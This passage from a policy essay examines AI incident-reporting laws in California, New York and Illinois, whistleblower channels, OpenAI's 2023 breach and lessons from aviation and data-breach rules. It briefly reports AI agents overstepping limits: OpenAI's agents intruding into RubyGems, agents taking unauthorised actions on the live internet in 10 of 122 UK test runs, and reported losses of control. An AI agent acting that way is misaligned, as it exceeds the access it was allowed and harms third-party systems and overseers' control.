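Large frontier developers must also set up an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously. They must update the person who raised a concern every month and share the complaints and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director accused of wrongdoing in a complaint does not see it. That exclusion would have been useful at OpenAI in 2024, when the chief executive was among the directors leading the board's safety committee.

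Illinois has added its own whistleblower rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger requirements for internal reporting among the law's distinctive features. None of the ten sections of New York's RAISE Act is devoted to whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act also lacks whistleblower protections, although the longer draft that preceded it had some. The omission is odd because the bill's reporting channel is open to the public, so an employee could use it to report an incident but would have to rely on other laws for protection against being fired.

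### Whether the gap is a mistake

The states probably left out breaches like OpenAI's on purpose. The California Legislature wrote that it was concerned with catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", and with alerting the authorities when a model's abilities might threaten the public. SB 53 mentions trade secrets only to protect them when companies or officials release information. The law requires large developers to publish how they secure the weights of unreleased models, but not how they protect the research behind those models.

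There are decent arguments for stopping there. Weights are definite files, and a company can usually tell whether someone gained access to them, whereas an algorithmic secret can leak through a paragraph in a chat or a remark at lunch. A duty to report every leak of useful knowledge would be hard to comply with and would produce many trivial reports. Those reports would also go to a state emergency office, which is less suited to receive them than the FBI because it has no particular ability to catch spies or judge the value of a training method.

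Lawmakers could avoid most of this with a narrower rule that requires a report when an outsider gets into a system where a frontier developer keeps unpublished research on how to train its models. The company would have to decide only whether someone had broken into such a system, not how valuable the stolen material was. On the known facts, this rule would have covered the 2023 breach, and it would not apply to a remark overheard at a party.

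The injury condition for stolen weights is much harder to defend. Supporters of SB 53 argued for incident reports as an early warning. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, wrote in *AI Safety Newsletter #63* that governments need to hear about incidents so they can "intervene before they escalate into catastrophic outcomes". The main reason to worry about stolen weights is what the thief may do with them later, so a report due only after someone has died or been injured comes too late for that kind of intervention.

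The condition may be an accident of drafting. The wider wording in the whistleblower chapter shows that California's drafters had considered counting property damage, but they gave no reason in SB 53 for leaving it out of the reporting duty. They may have wanted to spare companies from reporting every unauthorised login. They could have done this without requiring an injury by setting a limit on severity, such as evidence that someone copied the weights.

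New York got the narrower rule through a political compromise. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 required large AI companies to report safety incidents that could include "breaches by external threat actors", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. It also allowed fines of up to $30 million. The governor insisted on bringing the law largely into line with California's. She signed it in December 2025, a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). A common standard was presumably easier to defend against Washington than fifty different ones, but New York also copied the weakest part of California's law.

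Some experts on the California law now want it to produce more information. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how to carry out the law, with Scott Singer as lead writer. The report describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma: lawmakers who act before they understand AI may entrench bad rules, but waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the government ways to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* argues that California still has to ensure "that sufficient information on serious incidents is reported to the government".

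Several people who worked on the report have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the answer. One now works at the California office that receives the incident reports, another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group at OpenAI. These jobs give them practical knowledge of the subject but are also a reason to look for support elsewhere. GovAI has also recommended that reporting rules cover near misses, but two of the report's writers work there, so its support is not independent. Copied weights that nobody has yet misused are close to a near miss.

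California is also considering new legislation. On 18 November 2026 it published recommendations for closing what it called a federal oversight "gap". They include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to Varona (2026). Security standards could matter more for a case like OpenAI's than a faster reporting deadline, because they could require companies to protect internal research better before anyone steals it.

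Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year and recommend whether to change them. This required review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the yearly reports must include any recommended changes to the law as a whole, so officials there could propose dropping the injury condition. The first of those reports is due from New York in 2028.

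## What reporting duties achieve and what they discourage

Extending these laws to break-ins like OpenAI's would help only if companies responded by reporting more. They might instead investigate less, write less down and interpret the definitions as narrowly as possible. Both responses have occurred in other industries, and the rules about who receives a report and how they may use it seem to strongly influence which one companies choose.

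### Whether punishment drives incidents underground

Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, argued after the Hugging Face intrusion that policy should above all "maximize rapid disclosure". Buie-Moltz writes in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that Laseter thought the worst outcome would be companies hiding weaknesses because they expected a report to bring automatic penalties or an unwarranted shutdown. Regulators could then know less than before.

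The worry that penalties discourage reporting is reasonable, but fear of punishment poorly explains OpenAI's silence about its 2023 breach. No AI regulator was waiting to penalise the company, and the FBI would have treated it as the victim of a crime. Its executives still told nobody outside the company, reportedly because they saw no need. Removing penalties takes away one reason to hide an incident, but companies would still need a reason to report it.

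Chris Parker, another Darden professor, suggested product recalls as a model. Manufacturers sometimes discover defects that customers and regulators cannot see, so a recall system needs incentives to disclose and repair them, and credible consequences for companies that don't. A legislature can apply the same idea to break-ins by protecting companies that report promptly and fining those that conceal. Fear of punishment would then push companies towards reporting, because the offence would be the cover-up, as it was when Uber's security chief concealed the hack.

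The AI industry set out its own position two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The brief separates three activities that people often confuse:

- **Information sharing** is a continuing exchange of findings and warnings among developers, researchers and governments, usually before anything in particular has gone wrong.
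- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition, generally because a law requires it.
- **Incident response** is the urgent work of containing an incident and repairing the damage.

In this scheme's terms, OpenAI responded to the 2023 breach but, as far as anyone knows, did not report it or share information about it with other developers.

The Forum worries that companies will share less if telling a competitor about a weakness also obliges them to tell a regulator. It wants companies to share near misses mainly through voluntary channels, and it wants reporting rules to define precisely what companies must report and to set deadlines that leave time for analysis. But the Forum represents the companies that such rules would bind, including OpenAI, and most of these recommendations would give them fewer compulsory reports or more time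 to write them. The Forum also says that the first year of its sharing agreement led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gives no example that an outsider could check.

Its request for precise definitions is still a good one. OpenAI did not report its agents' intrusion into RubyGems in May 2026 to the European authorities, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that this may be partly due to uncertainty about what the duty covers. The case also counts against relying on voluntary reports, since OpenAI could have reported the intrusion whether or not the law required it.

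### Seven choices in designing a system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes each system by seven design choices. The table lists these choices for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary reports from people who work in US aviation. The last column suggests choices for a system for reporting stolen AI research, which the paper does not cover.

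| Choice | Main options | ASRS | Stolen AI research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning | Catching the thief and warning other targets |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, outsiders and governments | Pilots and other aviation staff, to NASA | The company, or an employee if it stays silent, to an agency that can investigate |
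| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Security |
| Stage of the risk | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Mainly hazards and near misses | Any break-in, because the harm may never be visible |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory, because often only the company knows |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes identifying details | The agency knows the company's name and withholds it from competitors |
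| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | NASA alerts the industry to hazards | An investigation and warnings to other companies |

Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually require opposite design choices. People describe their mistakes more freely to someone who can't punish them, but accountability depends on the power to punish. A government that wants both may need two systems, such as a confidential one for collecting lessons and another that lets a regulator audit companies.

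The study is more useful for designing a reporting system than for deciding whether to have one, because it does not include a full cost-benefit analysis. It also excludes incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, and warns that these may need different procedures.

### What aviation can and cannot teach

Advocates of protected reporting cite aviation more than any other industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has NASA run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) because NASA has no power over airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA cannot use them to punish people, with certain exceptions. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot describes reporting a minor episode of ambiguous wording and overlapping radio transmissions. Filing promptly also gave the pilot limited immunity for an inadvertent violation,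 but not for a deliberate one.

The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that other sources missed. The AI Incident Database credits much of aviation's safety record to the industry's habit of recording and analysing its failures.

That may well be right, but nobody can say how much of the credit belongs to ASRS. Airlines must also report certain accidents, which an independent board investigates. The FAA runs several other voluntary programmes, and aircraft have improved enormously since 1975. The two million reports show that aviation staff trust the system enough to use it, but not how many crashes it has prevented.

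American railways provide a rough test of whether the design works outside aviation. The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS and also chose NASA to run its version, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Evidently, a neutral recipient and a promise of confidentiality were not enough to persuade most companies to join. An AI programme would have far fewer leading developers to persuade, which should help. But Wei and Heim point out that these companies compete fiercely and already resist sharing technical details, and that AI has almost none of the labour unions that help run some of aviation's other programmes.

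Legislators can also require reports while protecting the people who make them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents involving AI agents, gives the example of the European Union's aviation rules. They combine compulsory and voluntary reports with the removal of identifying details and a "just culture", which broadly means that people don't face punishment for honest mistakes.

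Aviation's reporting system is a weaker guide to reporting theft. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects individuals who might otherwise lose a licence, whereas OpenAI's executives decided to stay silent about the 2023 breach. The nearest equivalent would be the outside reporting channel that the "right to warn" signatories wanted for employees. But OpenAI's employees would have needed protection mainly from their employer, so immunity from a regulator's penalties would have done little for them.

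Airlines also have less to lose than AI companies by sharing lessons, because a competitor gains little from knowing that a radio instruction was confusing. The public finds out when a reporting system fails to prevent a crash, but the theft of research may go unnoticed, so a government could run a failing system for years without realising it.

### What breach-notification laws have achieved

Laws on stolen personal data are a closer comparison because they also require companies to disclose break-ins. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. This is probably because companies took fewer risks with data when they expected to have to explain a breach to an attorney general.

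This is a problem for Laseter's argument, because an attorney general can sue. If the explanation is right, some of the benefit came from the fear of lawsuits that he wants to reduce. But the study measured complaints, and many victims of identity theft never file one. States that tighten their breach laws may adopt other protections around the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one rule.

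Kesari also examined a loophole in some states' laws, which exempted breaches of encrypted data because a thief normally cannot read it. Companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Companies have used the wording of an exemption to avoid reporting breaches it was plainly not meant to cover. The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois would let them do the same, because stolen weights must cause an injury before the theft has to be reported. Carmakers behaved similarly when US rules left it unclear which documents about safety defects they had to hand over. They gave regulators confusing answers during investigations and denied that problems were safety-related, and one manufacturer later recalled vehicles over a problem it had denied was safety-related.

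Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. They recommend requiring reports of defined incidents and using voluntary and public reports to catch the rest. A legal duty can add many reports. By one estimate, medical device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the US regulator's central database because the law requires them to.

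The 10.1% figure is weak evidence about the theft of AI research. Researchers can count identity theft complaints because people notice strange charges on their accounts, but no one files a complaint when a rival laboratory uses stolen research to train a model more cheaply. The incentives also differ. When a company loses customers' data, the customers bear much of the harm, so a duty to report makes the company take that harm more seriously. A company already has a strong reason to protect its own research because it bears the commercial loss from a theft. A duty to report would mainly make it consider the harm to others, such as the danger from a hostile state that obtains the research.

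### Why candid reports are risky to write

The details that make a report useful to engineers can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor in court. Hoefer notes that a candid report may explain what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time.

Suppose a company reports: "The intruder used a password that a contractor had posted in a public channel. In January, a security engineer asked for it to be changed, but nobody changed it until April." Other companies could immediately search their own channels for passwords. But a lawyer suing the company could use the same report to show that it had known about the problem since January.

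Companies can respond to reporting duties by finding out less about their own incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, says that firms bury investigators' findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and that there is evidence of this in cyber insurance. Research by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, cited by Wei and Heim, suggests that companies may keep less documentation if they fear it will be used against them. A duty to report could therefore leave everyone, including the company, less informed.

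Legal protection might encourage reporting. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The survey measured only stated intentions, however, and a physician afraid of a malpractice suit is in a different position from a company with a legal department.

Liability was probably a smaller concern for OpenAI in 2023 than it would be for a hospital. The known victim was the company itself, and the hacker reportedly took no information about customers who might have sued. Investors or partners might have had questions, but OpenAI had more reason to fear losing secrets and looking careless. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and cites the difficulty of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. Immunity from lawsuits does not reduce that fear, but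 letting companies leave the research itself out of their reports does.

### Confidential filing, immunity and delayed publication

Lawmakers have several ways to make candour less dangerous, and each gives something up.

Confidential filing works fairly well for thefts of research, but outsiders cannot tell whether the agency acted on the report. Confidentiality may also protect companies less than they expect, since a court may be able to obtain a report that journalists cannot. Wei and Heim list this among the questions lawmakers should settle in advance.

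Immunity encourages fuller reports but can take away an injured person's claim for compensation. It also weakens the incentive to be careful, since a negligent company could escape the consequences by reporting. A narrower rule would prevent plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from other sources. The safe harbour that Kolt and colleagues proposed could work this way. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory "good faith" credits for companies that disclose near misses. Immunity does the least harm in those cases because nobody has been hurt. It would also do little harm after a theft like the one in 2023, but it might not persuade many companies to come forward, because they would face few claims for compensation anyway.

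Delayed publication suits research theft better than most other incidents, because research loses its value as the field moves on. A rule requiring a public account within a year of the all-hands meeting would have produced one by April 2024, about three months before the Times article. But customers who chose OpenAI during that year would not have known about the breach, and other companies with the same weakness would have needed a private warning.

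The states' anonymised yearly summaries protect companies by leaving out detail, but anonymity is hard to preserve in a small industry. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narrative with categories broad enough for each to contain several reports. Aviation has enough reports to fill such categories easily. If California published a category called "theft of research from a leading AI developer" with one entry, reporters would have only a few companies to ask about it. To protect the company, the state would have to merge the entry into a broader category such as "security incidents", and the public would learn almost nothing from it.

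The best approach to a case like OpenAI's is probably some combination of a prompt confidential report, limits on using that report in court, and a short public account after a fixed delay. The company would still have to decide at the start whether it had anything to report.

### Near misses and hidden harm

According to Hoefer, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends including near misses in the rules and encouraging companies to report early and candidly. Most definitions used in policy leave near misses out. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that the EU's definition and that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, both require harm to have already occurred.

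One argument for reporting near misses is that they are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A system that counted only serious injuries would have missed nearly all of these warnings. Wei and Heim agree with GovAI about the value of near misses, but this is not independent support because they began their study at GovAI, which also helped fund it.

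The Frontier Model Forum replies that broad definitions would bury important reports under trivial ones. This is convincing for blocked attacks, because large companies constantly receive malicious emails and an agency gains little from hearing about each one. It is less convincing for successful break-ins. A nurse who catches a wrong dose knows the patient is unharmed, but OpenAI couldn't know whether its hacker would keep, delete or sell the messages. If companies must report only incidents that cause harm, OpenAI can honestly say it knows of none. A rule covering every successful break-in to a research system would mean the company didn't have to guess whether harm would follow.

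### Why counts mislead without rates

Once companies report incidents, people will compare them by the number reported. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, warns that a count means little without the number of opportunities for an incident. If reported AI harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, or people may be using them twice as much or noticing more of the failures.

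An invented example with two AI companies shows how far a count can mislead:

| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious attempts to break in | 600 | 50 |
| Successful break-ins | 6 | 4 |
| Break-ins the company notices and reports | 6 | 2 |
| Success rate implied by the reports | 1% | 4% |
| True success rate | 1% | 8% |

Company A reports three times as many break-ins as company B, but an attempt on B is eight times as likely to succeed. Dividing each company's reported break-ins by the number of attempts correctly shows that A is more secure. It still makes the success rate of attempts on B look half as high as it is, because B fails to detect half its break-ins.

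Santoro makes an exception for self-driving cars because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. Controlled tests of AI agents can also produce a rate. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that this is not a failure rate for products on sale, because the testers allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. The 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI reported to California are even harder to interpret without the number of test runs that produced them.

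There may be no good denominator for calculating how often espionage attempts succeed. An automated scan of a company's website and a year-long operation by a foreign intelligence service could each count as one attempt. Spies also choose their targets, so a company might go years without an intrusion because nobody competent had tried. A regulator would learn more by hiring testers to attack every company in the same way and measuring how far they got and how quickly each company noticed.

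### Singapore's proposal for a pilot

At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Participants would first agree on common categories of incident and on what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. Wong took international aviation as his model. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* adds that participation could remain voluntary.

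Starting small is sensible, given how little anyone knows about which design suits AI. Common categories would also avoid the problem in US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, with some duplication. But the published proposal does not specify who would receive the reports, whether companies or employees would get any legal protection, or whether anyone would record how often people used the systems that failed. Aviation staff trust ASRS largely because of who receives its reports and the legal protection it offers, though the American railways show that even good arrangements of this kind may not attract many participants.

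Wong also wants governments and businesses that use AI models to report serious failures and near misses, since most information about the models' safety now comes from their developers. Such reports would help with agents that misbehave in a ministry's or a bank's systems, but they would not reveal a break-in at a developer's staff forum, which users cannot see. A government that did learn of a break-in might also hesitate to tell twenty others that a leading AI company in its country had just had its research stolen, at least until the company had fixed the flaw.
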